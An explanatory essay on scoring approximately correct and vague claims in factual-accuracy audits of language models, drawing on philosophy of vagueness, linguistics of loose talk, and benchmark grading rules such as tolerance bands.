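# How to Score Vague and Approximately Correct Claims

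## Rounded numbers, vague words and near misses

An audit of factual accuracy compares claims from a speaker or a language model with a record of the facts and counts how often they disagree. Most claims are clearly right or wrong, but it is harder to decide whether to count a nearly right claim as false. For example, a model asked how many UN Volunteers served worldwide in 2019 might answer 8,333, when the recorded figure is 8,282.

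Strictly, the answer 8,333 is wrong. But a reader who wanted a sense of the programme's size loses nothing by it, and counting 8,333 and 80,000 as equally wrong is an odd way to measure how far to trust the model. An auditor who accepts the answer, though, should say how far off an answer can be before it counts as wrong. The example comes from Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *SimpleQA Verified*, presents a benchmark of short factual questions and changes the grading rule, which reverses the verdict on this answer.

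### How an audit arrives at a falsehood rate

The falsehood rate is the share of checked claims that a grader, human or machine, scores false. To get it, the auditor splits the text into claims, finds a reference value for each (the figure or fact that she takes as correct), has the grader compare the two, and divides:

falsehood rate = claims scored false ÷ claims checked

If 6 of 40 checked claims are judged false, the rate is 15%, and changing the verdict on the 8,333 volunteers alone would change it by 2.5 percentage points.

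Splitting an answer into parts to check already involves a choice of unit. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for standards of truthfulness for AI systems, splits the sentence "It will rain in New York, and it will not rain in San Francisco" into two claims and would check each individually, in the context of what came before it. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests for language models, annotators give whole sentences a label such as "Contradiction" and write down what is wrong. An answer with ten claims spread over four sentences and one error among them has a falsehood rate of 10% by claim and 25% by sentence. Evans and colleagues also point out that a rate per claim encourages padding, since a system can lower it by adding obviously true claims.

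When a claim narrowly misses the reference value, the error may be in the reference value. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions with a single answer each. They kept a question only if two people independently arrived at the same answer. They then gave 1,000 of the questions to a third person and, after excluding the grader's mistakes and that person's own, estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. Some questions were ambiguous, for example about whether to give driving or flying distance. On others, reputable sources disagreed, as they do on the date when Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve.

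A falsehood rate is the share of checked claims that are false, so it leaves out questions that a model declines to answer. SimpleQA grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In the results that Wei and colleagues reported, GPT-4o answered 60.8% of all questions incorrectly and Claude 3 Opus 36.9%, but GPT-4o left only 1% unattempted and Claude 3 Opus 39.6%. Of the questions they attempted, both models answered about 61% incorrectly.

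### Three kinds of inexact claim

After settling all of that, the auditor still has to score claims that are somewhat off. These come in three kinds, which audits often fail to distinguish.

Behind a rounded or approximate number stands an exact fact, so its error has a size. Some definite number of volunteers served in 2019. The absolute error is the distance between the claimed and the reference value in the units of the quantity, here 8,333 − 8,282 = 51 volunteers. The relative error is that distance divided by the size of the reference value, 51 ÷ 8,282, or about 0.6%. Had the model rounded to 8,300, it would have erred by 18 volunteers, or 0.2%. (8,333 is not a rounding of 8,282 at all, just a slightly wrong number. An auditor might well care about that, but both errors lie on one scale.)

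The same absolute error can be large or small in relative terms. An error of 51 is 17% of the population of a village of 300, but only about 0.003% of the population of a city of two million. Relative error also needs a quantity with a meaningful zero. If someone dates a 1985 event to 1995, the relative error is 0.5%, which is smaller than the error about the volunteers. That percentage is meaningless because the calendar's starting point is arbitrary, so errors in dates shouldn't be divided by the year. Relative error is also undefined when the reference value is zero.

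Suppose the model had answered that "a large number" of volunteers served. An auditor who looks up the record and finds 8,282 still can't tell whether the answer is correct. "Large" is a vague predicate: it has no agreed sharp boundary, and it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. More research often settles a doubtful case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry, a boy may be a borderline case of "obese" only because people are judging by eye, and his mother can make progress by calculating his body mass index. But what makes a word vague is having borderline cases that no possible inquiry could settle. The entry's example is a man 1.8 metres tall. Even if we measured him to the micrometre and surveyed every speaker of English, we still couldn't settle whether he is tall. Naming the comparison group doesn't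 help, because "tall for an eighteenth-century French man" also has borderline cases.

An auditor can easily confuse vagueness with lack of detail or with ambiguity. The claim "between 5,000 and 10,000 volunteers served" gives little detail, but it isn't vague, because its limits are exact, and it is true. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is ambiguous. As Evans and colleagues note, it is true if "biggest" refers to height and false if it refers to volume, but a speaker can clear this up by saying which he meant. He can't settle a borderline case of "tall" in the same way, because declaring that the word means at least 180 cm gives it a new meaning for the occasion.

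In ordinary speech, people seem to distinguish approximate numbers from vague words. Sauerland and Stateva (2007), in *Scalar vs. Epistemic Vagueness*, observe that "approximately fifty tapas" and "exactly fifty tapas" sound fine, while "approximately Beef Stroganoff" sounds wrong. They think this is because words such as "approximately" adjust how precisely the listener reads a point on a scale. "Fifty" and "6 o'clock" name such points, but "heap" and "Beef Stroganoff" do not. Some linguists instead treat all inexactness in language as one phenomenon, and the boundary is not always obvious. Sauerland and Stateva group "bald", a standard philosopher's example of a vague word, with the numbers because having no hair at all is a precise condition. The test is still useful in an audit, because if "exactly" fits in front of a word, there is probably a reference value to look up.

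In other near misses, such as a wrong day or four names out of five, the facts are exact and the answer plainly differs from them, but the auditor has no scale for measuring the difference. One SimpleQA question asks for the day on which an album went gold, and the answer is October 23, 2018. October 24, 2018 is off by a day and October 23, 2017 is off by a year, but each gets exactly one of the three parts of the date wrong. Which error is larger depends on whether one counts days or parts, and the question doesn't specify which to count. Lists have the same problem. If the correct list has five names, an answer that gives four of them and stops might be 80% right, while an answer that gives four and adds a wrong name contains both an omission and an invention.

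Many benchmarks allow no near misses for names and categories. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a question asks which Dutch player scored in a World Cup match. The correct answer is Wout Weghorst, and the reply "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" counts as incorrect. *SQuID* (2026), a benchmark of questions about satellite images, accepts counts and percentages within a tolerance range but requires an exact match for answers that name a category. This scoring convention is workable, but it does not show that a wrong name is always a worse mistake than a wrong number.

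### Why any cutoff for "tall" looks arbitrary

An auditor might hope to turn vague words into numbers by decree: a man is tall from 180 cm up, and anyone who calls a shorter man tall has said something false. The sorites paradox explains why that is uncomfortable. The name comes from the Greek for "heap", and the argument usually goes back to Eubulides, in the fourth century BC. Applied to the heights of adult men it runs like this:

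1. A man of 2,000 mm is tall.
2. If a man of some height is tall, then a man one millimetre shorter is tall too.
3. So a man of 1,999 mm is tall, and therefore a man of 1,998 mm, and so on.
4. After 500 such steps, a man of 1,500 mm is tall.
5. But a man of 1,500 mm is not tall.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Sorites Paradox* (1997) lists three conditions for a sorites argument: a word is true of the first item in a series and false of the last, the series is ordered by whatever determines whether the word applies (such as height, age or number of grains), and neighbouring items differ little or not at all. Most vague words that turn up in an audit, such as "expensive", "recent" or "densely populated", meet these conditions.

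Step 2 is the doubtful step, and setting a cutoff is a way of denying it. If the cutoff is 1,800 mm, "he is tall" is true of one man and false of another who is a millimetre shorter, though nobody could tell them apart across a room and nothing in how people use the word marks that point. A cutoff of 1,790 mm has the same problem. But doing without a cutoff is just as hard. The series starts with tall men and ends with men who are not tall, so by ordinary logic it must include a last tall man. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, competent speakers apparently "both must, and must not, draw a line".

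Some philosophers, called epistemicists, hold that "tall" has a perfectly sharp boundary but that nobody can know where it lies. Even if they are right, the auditor's 180 cm cutoff is a guess that no inquiry will ever confirm. Adding a third verdict, "borderline", doesn't solve the problem either, because she then has to draw two lines, one between tall and borderline and one between borderline and not tall, and the same argument applies to each.

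A version of the argument also works for approximate numbers. If "John arrived at 6 o'clock" is still true when he came one second late, it should be true when he came two seconds late, and so on through the evening. The auditor can avoid this by requiring that he arrived at exactly six. That standard may be harsh, but it isn't arbitrary, and vague words like "tall" have no equivalent.

### Degree of truth and probability

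If a borderline claim is neither clearly true nor clearly false, one might give it a degree of truth, which is a value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). A degree of truth is easy to confuse with a probability because both are numbers from 0 to 1.

If a man behind a closed door is equally likely to be 2 metres tall or 1.5 metres tall, the claim "he is tall" has a probability of 0.5. The claim is either true or false, and opening the door settles which. If a man of 1.8 metres is instead standing in plain view beside a tape measure, "he is tall" might have a degree of truth of 0.5. Looking longer would not change that value, because there is nothing left to find out.

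Vague words can still be modelled with probabilities. The *Vagueness* article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contains a smooth curve for "tall". Each height's score is the probability that it exceeds a threshold drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 180 cm scores 0.5 and a man of 185 cm about 0.84. These probabilities reflect uncertainty about the word's threshold, since the man's height is known.

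An auditor who scores a claim 0.5 needs more evidence if the evidence is thin, but needs to decide how to interpret the wording if a word is vague. Evans and colleagues nonetheless suggest that evaluators score the accuracy of both kinds of claim on a single scale from 0 to 1. For a clear proposition, the score would be the probability that it is true, and for a vague one it would be "a fuzzier notion of accuracy". These scores are convenient to average, but you can't tell from the average whether the speaker's problem is thin evidence or vague wording.

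### Closeness to the truth and severity

*Truthful AI* treats inexact claims as a problem that any standard for AI speech must deal with. Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false where the system should have been able to recognise this. What is unacceptable depends on context. Evans and colleagues write that evaluators have to weigh how confidently the system spoke and how close the statement is to the truth, and they think closeness matters most for vague statements such as "It will happen around 2pm".

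The example is a good one, partly because it fits two of the kinds above. The event has an exact time, so an auditor can report that it began 25 minutes late. But "around" has no agreed limit. A 2:10 start surely passes and a 4:00 start surely does not, but 2:25 is borderline. Evans and colleagues give no formula for closeness, and they concede that evaluators may find it harder to score single statements consistently than to compare statements.

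They think the case for penalising severe falsehoods is more robust than the case for penalising small deviations. A severe falsehood is one that any well-informed person would judge obviously far from the truth, and they expect that avoiding these would prevent much of the harm. Rules against minor deviations may become desirable later, but they suspect that even then "sanctions should scale sharply with the severity of the violation".

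A plain average of accuracy scores does not do this, because many half-truths can outweigh a clear lie. They suggest scoring the falsity of each claim as (1 − accuracy)^*a* and raising *a* until the serious cases dominate. With *a* = 1, two half-truths of accuracy 0.5 weigh as much as one outright falsehood. With *a* = 3, each half-truth weighs 0.125, so it takes eight to equal one falsehood. The method is untested, and choosing *a* requires a judgement about harm that fact-checking cannot supply. It also does not settle the opening question. The claim of 8,333 volunteers would still be sanctioned, though lightly, and an auditor who reports a falsehood rate would still have to decide whether to count it.

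### The rival rules

Six rules compete to settle such cases.

- Under strict truth, any departure from the reference value makes a claim false, so 8,333 fails and so does 8,300.
- A grader can instead read the precision off the wording, which lets "about 8,300" pass and makes room for loose talk, the habit of saying what is not strictly true but close enough for the purpose at hand.
- With a fixed tolerance band, the auditor sets a range around the reference value in advance, of 1% for instance, and scores everything inside it true.
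- Partial credit replaces the verdict with a score that falls as the error grows, so that 8,333 earns nearly full marks.
- Degrees of truth do something similar for vague words, and "he is tall" might get 0.5 for a man of 180 cm.
- The last rule counts a vague claim as true only if it is true on every reasonable way of making its words precise, which a man of two metres passes and a man of 180 cm does not.

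## Strict truth and the looseness that wording allows

Strict truth has the advantage that the grader doesn't need to know why anyone wanted a figure or how much error they would accept. A good deal of linguistic evidence supports a grader who fails "8,300 volunteers" because the record gives 8,282, even though she may seem to misunderstand how people use round numbers.

### The case for strict truth

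Suppose someone tells John that Mary arrived at three o'clock, and John finds out that she came fifteen seconds after three. In *Pragmatic Halos*, the linguist Lasersohn (1999) grants that John would be unreasonable to complain, but thinks he would be right that the claim was literally false. The speaker could only reply that it was close enough to the truth for practical purposes.

"Mary arrived at three o'clock" seems to be strictly false if she arrived slightly after three, because "three o'clock" doesn't behave as if it meant "around three". If it did, a speaker could add the details without contradicting himself. "Mary arrived around three, though not until slightly after three" is fine, but "Although Mary arrived at three o'clock, she didn't arrive until slightly after three o'clock" sounds like a contradiction. Lasersohn put similar sentences to informants, who rejected by about ten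 to one the claim that a ball could be spherical yet oblong, and by a similar margin the claim that the townspeople could be asleep while some of them were awake. Other words give a different result. His informants all agreed that a yard could be triangular and have rounded corners, and "Although John is bald, he has some hair" is fine. Lasersohn takes "bald" to be vague in its literal meaning and "three o'clock" to have a sharp meaning that people use loosely.

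Speakers also tend to concede when corrected. Armstrong's *Truth and imprecision* gives an example in which Alf reports that 8,000 people attended a rally and Bea objects that this isn't true, since there were slightly fewer. Bea is being pedantic, but Alf could naturally answer "OK, fine, you're right". If his claim had been true as it stood, he would have had nothing to concede.

Lauer's *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack* gives an example that should worry anyone who wants to count round numbers as correct. A asks B how many people will come to a council meeting, to find out whether there is enough coffee. B says "Thirty". When A then remarks that they will have a quorum, B has to reply that, actually, only 27 people are coming. "Thirty" was a perfectly good answer for the coffee, but B has to take it back, which he would not have needed to do if he had said "about thirty".

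Lauer's explanation is that anyone who asserts a sentence commits to acting as though they believe its literal content, even when everyone in the conversation understands them to mean something weaker. Because of this commitment, which is easy to withdraw, loose talk always carries some risk that the strict truth will matter later.

This is the best argument for strict grading in an audit. B was still in the room when the topic moved from coffee to quorums, and could explain what the claim had been for. When a figure in a reference work or a chatbot's answer is copied elsewhere, its new readers can't ask. A strict grader doesn't have to guess which of those later uses matter.

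### Pragmatic halos

Lasersohn still has to explain why people accept some false claims about arrival times but not others. To do this, he attaches to each expression a set of near-substitutes, which he calls its pragmatic halo. Here is how this works for "Mary arrived at three o'clock."

1. "Three o'clock" denotes a single instant, *i*.
2. The context supplies other times that differ from *i* only in ways that can be ignored in the conversation. Suppose there are two, *j* and *k*, with *j* closer to *i*. The halo of "three o'clock" is then the set {*i*, *j*, *k*}, ordered by closeness to *i*.
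3. Putting each of these times into the sentence in turn gives three sets of events: Mary's arrivals at *i*, her arrivals at *j* and her arrivals at *k*.
4. The sentence is true if the set of her arrivals at *i* has a member. It is close enough to true if any of the three sets has a member.

If Mary arrived once, at *k*, the sets for *i* and *j* are empty and the set for *k* contains her arrival, so the sentence is false but close enough to true.

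On this account, adding "exactly" to "Mary arrived at three o'clock" does not change its truth conditions. The word shrinks the halo by removing the times furthest from *i*. If it removes *k* and leaves *j*, Mary's arrival at *k* is no longer close enough. The halo need not shrink all the way to *i*, because hardly anyone worries about milliseconds. A host may say that a guest came at exactly three when she came a little more than a second later.

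The width of a halo depends on what people are trying to do. Lasersohn imagines attackers waiting for a town to fall asleep. They can accept "the townspeople are asleep" if a few insomniacs are awake at home, but not if the few people awake are lookouts, even if the number awake is the same. He offers no formula for what can be ignored, so a grader who adopts his theory can ask whether each error matters for the purpose at hand, but still has to decide how wide the halo is.

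Small allowances can also add up. Suppose that fifteen minutes either way doesn't matter, and that anywhere on Mary's block counts as home. Mary reaches her block at 3:14 and goes indoors much later. By Lasersohn's rule for combining halos, "Mary arrived home at three" is close enough to true. He is intuitively inclined to accept this, though he sketches a way to tighten the rule. An auditor who splits the sentence into a claim about time and a claim about place will pass both without noticing how loose the whole sentence is.

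Lasersohn feels that "John has seven chairs" is true even if John has more than seven, but that "John has exactly seven chairs" is not true in that case. So with counts, "exactly" does seem to change the truth conditions. If he is right, "8,000 volunteers served" is literally true when 8,282 served, and only figures above 8,282 are strictly false. Few auditors would want to score answers to "how many?" that way, so a strict grader must first decide that a bare count means "exactly this many".

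The more serious problem is that statements of measurement are hardly ever strictly true. Mary's arrival takes a moment or two, so it doesn't happen at a single instant, and Lasersohn accepts that "Mary arrived at three o'clock" is never true in the real world. A speaker who wants to be truthful can say that she arrived between 2:59 and 3:01, though he notes that people find this pedantically precise, although it is a weaker claim. An audit that applied his standard strictly would find 100% of statements giving an exact clock time false. In practice, a strict grader compares "three o'clock" with a log that reads 3:00, which someone has already rounded. She is checking agreement with the record, at the record's level of precision. A count such as 8,282 volunteers doesn't have this problem, since it can be exactly right.

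### If vague sentences are never true

Some philosophers have taken strictness a good deal further. Braun and Sider (2007), in *Vague, So Untrue*, argue that sentences with vague words in them are never true, whatever the facts. Their argument is short:

1. A sentence is true or false only if it has a unique meaning.
2. A vague word such as "red" has many equally good candidates for its meaning, and nothing about how people use the word picks out one of them.
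3. So a sentence containing a vague word has no unique meaning, and is neither true nor false.

Braun and Sider support the opening premise by comparing vagueness with ambiguity. A sentence with an ambiguous word is neither true nor false until something settles which meaning applies. Context usually settles the meaning of an ambiguous word, but it rarely if ever removes all the vagueness from a vague one. Braun and Sider therefore accept that "Snow is white" and "A man with no hairs on his head is bald" are not true.

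They don't recommend that anyone stop saying such things. In their view, people normally ignore vagueness, and this does no harm as long as what they say is approximately true, meaning true on every legitimate way of making it precise. "A man with no hairs on his head is bald" passes this test. "Five piled stones are a heap" fails because it is true on some ways of making "heap" precise and false on others, so people hesitate to assert or deny it. Supporters of a rival theory use the same test as an account of truth itself. A later section discusses these ways of making claims precise.

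On Braun and Sider's view, vague claims are neither true nor false. The falsehood rate for vague claims is therefore 0% if the auditor counts only false claims, and 100% if she counts every claim that isn't true. Neither rate is informative, so she needs approximate truth and approximate falsehood to get a usable result. A claim is approximately false if it is false on every legitimate way of making it precise. Once she uses these notions, it makes little practical difference whether Braun and Sider are right about strict truth.

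Sticking to numbers doesn't avoid the problem either. The total in "8,282 volunteers served in 2019" depends on what "volunteers" and "served" mean. For example, it's unclear whether someone who signed up in December and withdrew after a day served. If different reasonable answers give different totals, the claim isn't even approximately true.

Approximate truth in this sense does not cover near misses. Braun and Sider illustrate this with a jar that holds 256,292 pennies. The claim that it holds 256,291 is approximately true in the everyday sense but not in theirs, because no legitimate way of making the words precise would make the claim true. The same applies to 8,333 volunteers.

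### Whether a rounded figure can be literally true

Armstrong thinks the strict view concedes too much. He holds that "8,000 people attended" can be literally true when 7,998 people attended a rally. By one principle, people should assert only what they take to be true. By another, what they assert is normally the literal meaning of their words. If both principles hold and "8,000" literally means exactly 8,000, then honest people routinely break the rules of assertion.

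Relevance theorists, who explain conversation as a trade-off between useful information and mental effort, drop the principle about truth. As Armstrong describes their view, speakers aim at relevance, and a rounded figure can be more relevant than an exact one. He objects that people routinely learn things such as the time of day from strangers they have no special reason to think careful, and he doubts that they could if assertion carried no general commitment to truth. He adds that people are also imprecise when they aren't communicating. For example, someone told that 198 students came to a lecture may remember that there were two hundred.

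Lasersohn keeps the principle about truth but applies it to what speakers get across, which need not be the literal meaning. Armstrong objects that this makes nearly everything people say literally false, and he considers that reason enough to reject the account. He proposes instead that an expression can have several literal contents at once in a single context, so that one sentence can express several propositions, and he concludes that imprecise claims can be true. Braun and Sider, writing about vagueness, also start from words with many candidate meanings, but they conclude that nothing vague is true.

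He accepts that he has to explain the evidence for strictness, including both the contradictions and the fact that people like Alf back down. Carter, in *The Dynamics of Loose Talk*, has a good argument against a similar view, on which "9 o'clock" has a loose sense as well as a strict one. Words with two senses can switch between them within a sentence, as in "Mary's lunch was delicious, but Tom's lasted hours", where "lunch" is first food and then an event. "Lena arrived at 9pm, but she did not arrive before 9:02pm" does not allow such a switch. Also, neither sense of "lunch" is the correct one, while "exactly" always takes a listener back to the strict sense of "9 o'clock".

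Carter agrees with Lasersohn that loose claims are literally false. But he thinks the looseness follows rules built into the language, and that Lasersohn's halo account is wrong about some of them, including the rule for denials. If Lena came at 9:02 and the exact minute doesn't matter, "Lena didn't arrive at 9 o'clock" is literally true but a bad thing to say, because it communicates that she didn't arrive anywhere near nine. On the halo account, the denial counts as close enough to true as long as there is some time near nine at which she did not arrive, so it would pass even if she came at exactly nine.

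The order of the clauses also matters. "Lena arrived at 9 o'clock, but she did not arrive at 9 o'clock exactly" is acceptable, but "Lena did not arrive at 9 o'clock exactly, but she arrived at 9 o'clock" is not, though both have the same truth conditions. To explain this, Carter models a conversation as a set of open possibilities and a list of which differences between them matter. When someone asserts "Lena arrived at 9 o'clock", listeners rule out every possibility that differs in a way that matters from one where she came at nine. When someone uses "exactly", all differences in who arrived at nine start to matter and continue to matter, so speakers can no longer make the loose claim.

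If 8,282 volunteers served and an auditor passes the claim "8,300 volunteers served", she should fail "the number of volunteers was not 8,300". Strict truth would pass that second claim, so it isn't always the harsher rule. Once an answer has given one figure to the last digit, the auditor has reason to hold later figures of the same kind to that standard.

### Reading the precision off the wording

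None of this yet says how wide the band around "8,300" should be. The usual starting point is an observation by the linguist Manfred Krifka, which Lauer reports: people tend to take round numbers as approximate and other numbers as precise. Carter borrows Krifka's explanation and works it out for clock times. He supposes that speakers choose among scales, some coarser than others:

| Times on the scale | What "9 o'clock" covers | What "9:02" covers |
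|---|---|---|
| Hours | 30 minutes either side | not on this scale |
| Half-hours | 15 minutes either side | not on this scale |
| Quarter-hours | 7.5 minutes either side | not on this scale |
| Minutes | 30 seconds either side | 30 seconds either side |

A listener who hears "9:02" can reason that if the speaker had been working to the nearest quarter of an hour, "9 o'clock" would have conveyed the same thing with less trouble. So the speaker must be working in minutes. A listener who hears "9 o'clock" can't work out the scale in this way, because that time is on all four. ("Less trouble" doesn't just mean shorter. "Fifteen minutes" takes longer to say than "twelve minutes", but in the relevant sense it is the cheaper expression.)

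People seem to round with the listener's purpose in mind. In *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling the Time* (2002), the psychologists Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber describe asking strangers for the time. Most rounded to the nearest five minutes, including many with digital watches, even though reading out the exact minute would have been easier for them. People rounded less when the person asking said his own watch wasn't working properly. A grader who treats "ten past four" as exact to the minute will therefore misread many honest answers.

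For ordinary decimal numbers, one can turn Krifka's observation into a scoring rule. Find the last digit that isn't zero and take its place value as the unit of rounding, *u*. The claim is true if the reference value lies within *u*/2 of the claimed figure. "8,300" ends in zeros after the hundreds, so *u* is 100 and the band runs from 8,250 to 8,350. "8,282" is given to the last digit, and since volunteers come in whole numbers it covers only itself. (The auditor also needs a convention for values that fall exactly on an edge. Here both edges count as inside.)

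With 8,282 as the reference value, the rule gives these verdicts:

| Claim | Strict truth | Band from the wording | Verdict from the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,282 | true | 8,282 only | true |
| 8,280 | false | 8,275 to 8,285 | true |
| 8,300 | false | 8,250 to 8,350 | true |
| 8,333 | false | 8,333 only | false |
| 8,000 | false | 7,500 to 8,500 | true |
| 9,000 | false | 8,500 to 9,500 | false |
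| 10,000 | false | 5,000 to 15,000 | true |

The top half of the table looks sensible. 8,300 passes and 8,333 fails, although it is only 33 higher, because someone who answers "8,333" implies that he knows the exact number of volunteers when he doesn't. Answering "8,300" doesn't imply this.

The bottom half is inconsistent, since 9,000 is off by 718 and fails, while 10,000 is off by 1,718, about 21%, and passes. This happens because the number of zeros at the end of a figure depends partly on luck. A writer who rounds 9,960 to the nearest hundred gets 10,000, the same figure as someone who rounds to the nearest ten thousand or who has counted exactly 10,000 people. So "8,300" might be rounded to the nearest hundred, rounded to the nearest ten, or exact, and a grader can't tell which from the digits alone.

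An auditor could treat every figure as precise to at least two significant figures. Then 10,000 would cover 9,500 to 10,500 and rightly fail. But 8,000 would cover only 7,950 to 8,050 and also fail, though many readers would accept it. She could instead look at nearby figures. In "8,282 in 2019 and 8,300 in 2020", the writer gives one count to the last digit, so it is fair to hold the other to the same precision. This is better than going by the digits alone, but it depends on the surrounding text, which short answers often lack.

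Writers can make a number's precision clear by writing "8.3 thousand" when it is precise to the nearest hundred, or "2.50" when it is precise to the nearest hundredth, since the last zero in "2.50" is optional. Zeros before the decimal point are harder to interpret because the writer has to include them. The rule also works badly for quantities that people don't count in tens. Under the rule, "9:15" is precise to the nearest minute or, at the loosest, the nearest five minutes, but on Carter's quarter-hour scale it can cover seven and a half minutes either side.

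Sometimes the question says how precise the answer should be. In AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions that Artificial Analysis released in 2025, the answer "25" is only partially correct if the right answer is 24.8 and the question asked for one decimal place. Under the wording rule, "25" is true because it covers 24.5 to 25.5. Both verdicts are reasonable, since the answer isn't false but is less precise than the question required. An auditor who wants a falsehood rate should keep such answers apart from the false ones, as a separate grade allows. The SimpleQA grader takes the required precision from the significant figures of the reference answer rather than from the claim, which is closer to using a fixed band.

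### "About", "exactly" and "more than"

"Exactly 8,300" is easy to score because "exactly" removes the allowance for rounding, so the claim is false if the true number is 8,282. But as Lasersohn noticed, even "exactly" usually allows a small deviation with times and measurements, so a grader who marks "exactly three o'clock" false for being half a second off is stricter than most speakers.

Lasersohn and Carter both think that words like "about" and "roughly" change a sentence's literal truth conditions rather than widen its halo, so that what was merely close enough becomes strictly true. Even a strict grader would mark "About 8,300 volunteers served" true if 8,282 served, provided that a difference of 18 is small enough to count as "about". A later section discusses how easily this lets speakers avoid being scored false.

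Lasersohn suggests that "loosely speaking, John is king" is true if John holds some kinglike position, such as president for life, but not if he is actually king. If a grader extended this treatment to numbers, "about 8,300" would be false when exactly 8,300 people served. Carter's "roughly" does include the exact value, and an audit should treat "about" the same way.

Carter takes "roughly" to allow every difference that could be ignored in any context, however strict the present conversation is. The band for "about 8,300" should then be at least as wide as the band for plain "8,300", so at least 8,250 to 8,350. Carter doesn't give an upper limit. The rule is hard to apply to "about 8,282", because the digits suggest an exact count and "about" suggests an approximation. The grader should go by "about", but then can't tell what unit the number was rounded to.

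"More than" sets only a lower limit. "More than 8,300" is false of 8,282, and the grader shouldn't widen the band just because the error is only 18. The speaker chose 8,300 as the limit. "More than 100 volunteers served" is true of 8,282, so a falsehood rate won't count it as an error, even though it is of little use to anyone who wanted to know the size of the programme.

### What a listener learns from "around 20"

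Since "about" and "around" have no agreed limit, any sharp band for them looks arbitrary. A 2023 model by Égré, Spector, Mortier and Verheyen doesn't use one. Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, describe the model's underlying idea that a vague expression has truth conditions with an open parameter. For "around *n*", the parameter is a width, *y*, and the claim is true if the number is within *y* of *n*. The speaker hasn't said what *y* is, so the listener has to allow for several possibilities.

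Suppose a listener hears that "around 20 people came". Beforehand, he thought every number from 0 to 40 equally likely, so each of the 41 numbers had a probability of about 2.4%. He also thought every width from 0 to 20 equally likely and unrelated to how many people came. He now rules out every combination of number and width that would make the claim false.

If 20 people came, the claim is true on all 21 widths. If 15 came, it is true on the widths from 5 to 20, which is 16 of them. If nobody came, it is true only on the width of 20. Adding up the surviving combinations for all the numbers gives 21 + 2 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 441, and they are all equally likely. So the probability that *x* people came, given that the speaker was right to say "around 20", is

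(21 − |*x* − 20|) ÷ 441

| People who came | Widths on which "around 20" is true | Probability after hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 of 21 | 4.8% |
| 15 or 25 | 16 of 21 | 3.6% each |
| 10 or 30 | 11 of 21 | 2.5% each |
| 5 or 35 | 6 of 21 | 1.4% each |
| 0 or 40 | 1 of 21 | 0.2% each |

The listener has learned something without ruling out any number. The probability that the true number is between 15 and 25 has risen from 27% to 46%. "Between 10 and 30 people came" would instead give each number from 10 to 30 the same probability, 4.8%, and every other number zero. A speaker who thinks that 20 is the most likely number, and that numbers further away are gradually less likely, can convey this with "around" but not with "between". This is why Égré and Spector think that vague words can be strictly more informative than precise ones.

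An earlier result by the economist Barton Lipman seemed to show that vagueness could never beat precision when speaker and listener want the same thing. Égré and Spector reply that Lipman equated vagueness with unpredictable word choice, as when a speaker sometimes calls a man of 185 cm "tall" and sometimes "short". But someone who calls squares "rectangles" half the time and "rhombuses" the other half is unpredictable without being vague, since a square is clearly both. "Around" is vague because its meaning doesn't specify how wide a range it covers.

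The model describes what a listener should believe, but an auditor already knows the true number and so has to use the model differently. One natural way is to look at the middle column of the table and pass the claim if it is true on more than half of the widths. "Around 20" then passes for anything from 10 to 30. But this band depends on the assumption that widths up to 20 are all equally likely. If the listener expects widths of no more than 5, again all equally likely, the band shrinks to 18 to 22, because the claim is true on four of the six widths when 18 people came and on only three when 17 did. An auditor would have to find out what widths people have in mind when they say "around", and those widths probably differ between a seating plan and a street protest.

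## Fixed tolerance bands

An auditor who doesn't know how much leeway listeners give to "around 20" can set a limit herself and announce it before checking anything. For example, she might count a number as true if it lies within 5% of the reference value, and apply the same limit to every number.

Grading with a fixed tolerance band takes little computation, because the grader needs only the claimed value, the reference value and some arithmetic. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 436 problems in atmospheric science. Including reworded versions and versions with new numbers, there were 7,029 quantities to grade. A program marks each quantity correct if it is within 5% of the reference value. Ran and colleagues object to using language models as judges, as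 some earlier benchmarks in the field did, because such a judge may grade the same answer differently on a second run.

The limit is also public, so anyone who applies it to the same claims and reference values will get the same falsehood rate. A speaker who disputes a verdict has to show that the reference value is wrong. Since the auditor chose the limit before she saw the claims, she can't loosen it for speakers she likes.

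The drawback of a fixed band is that the grader ignores a claim's wording and purpose. With a 1% band, "8,333 volunteers" and "exactly 8,333 volunteers" both pass when 8,282 served. "Thirty people are coming" gets the same verdict whether the listener is making coffee or checking for a quorum.

### Absolute, relative and combined bands

Write *c* for the claimed value and *R* for the reference value. An absolute band allows a fixed error *a*, in the units of the quantity:

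|*c* − *R*| ≤ *a*

A relative band allows a fixed proportion *r* of the reference value:

|*c* − *R*| ≤ *r* × |*R*|

A combined band allows whichever of the two is larger, so that *a* becomes a floor under the relative band:

|*c* − *R*| ≤ max(*r* × |*R*|, *a*)

Here is what each accepts for four counts, with an absolute band of 50, a relative band of 1%, and a combined band of 1% with a floor of 2:

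| Reference value | Absolute (50) | Relative (1%) | Combined (1%, floor 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,282 | 8,232 to 8,332 | 8,200 to 8,364 | 8,200 to 8,364 |
| 300 | 250 to 350 | 297 to 303 | 297 to 303 |
| 12 | 0 to 62 | 12 only | 10 to 14 |
| 0 | 0 to 50 | 0 only | 0 to 2 |

The absolute band rejects 8,333, which falls outside it by one volunteer, but accepts 60 when the right answer is 12. The relative band handles both cases correctly but allows no error in small counts. The combined band applies its floor of 2 when the reference value is below 200, because 1% of the value is then less than 2.

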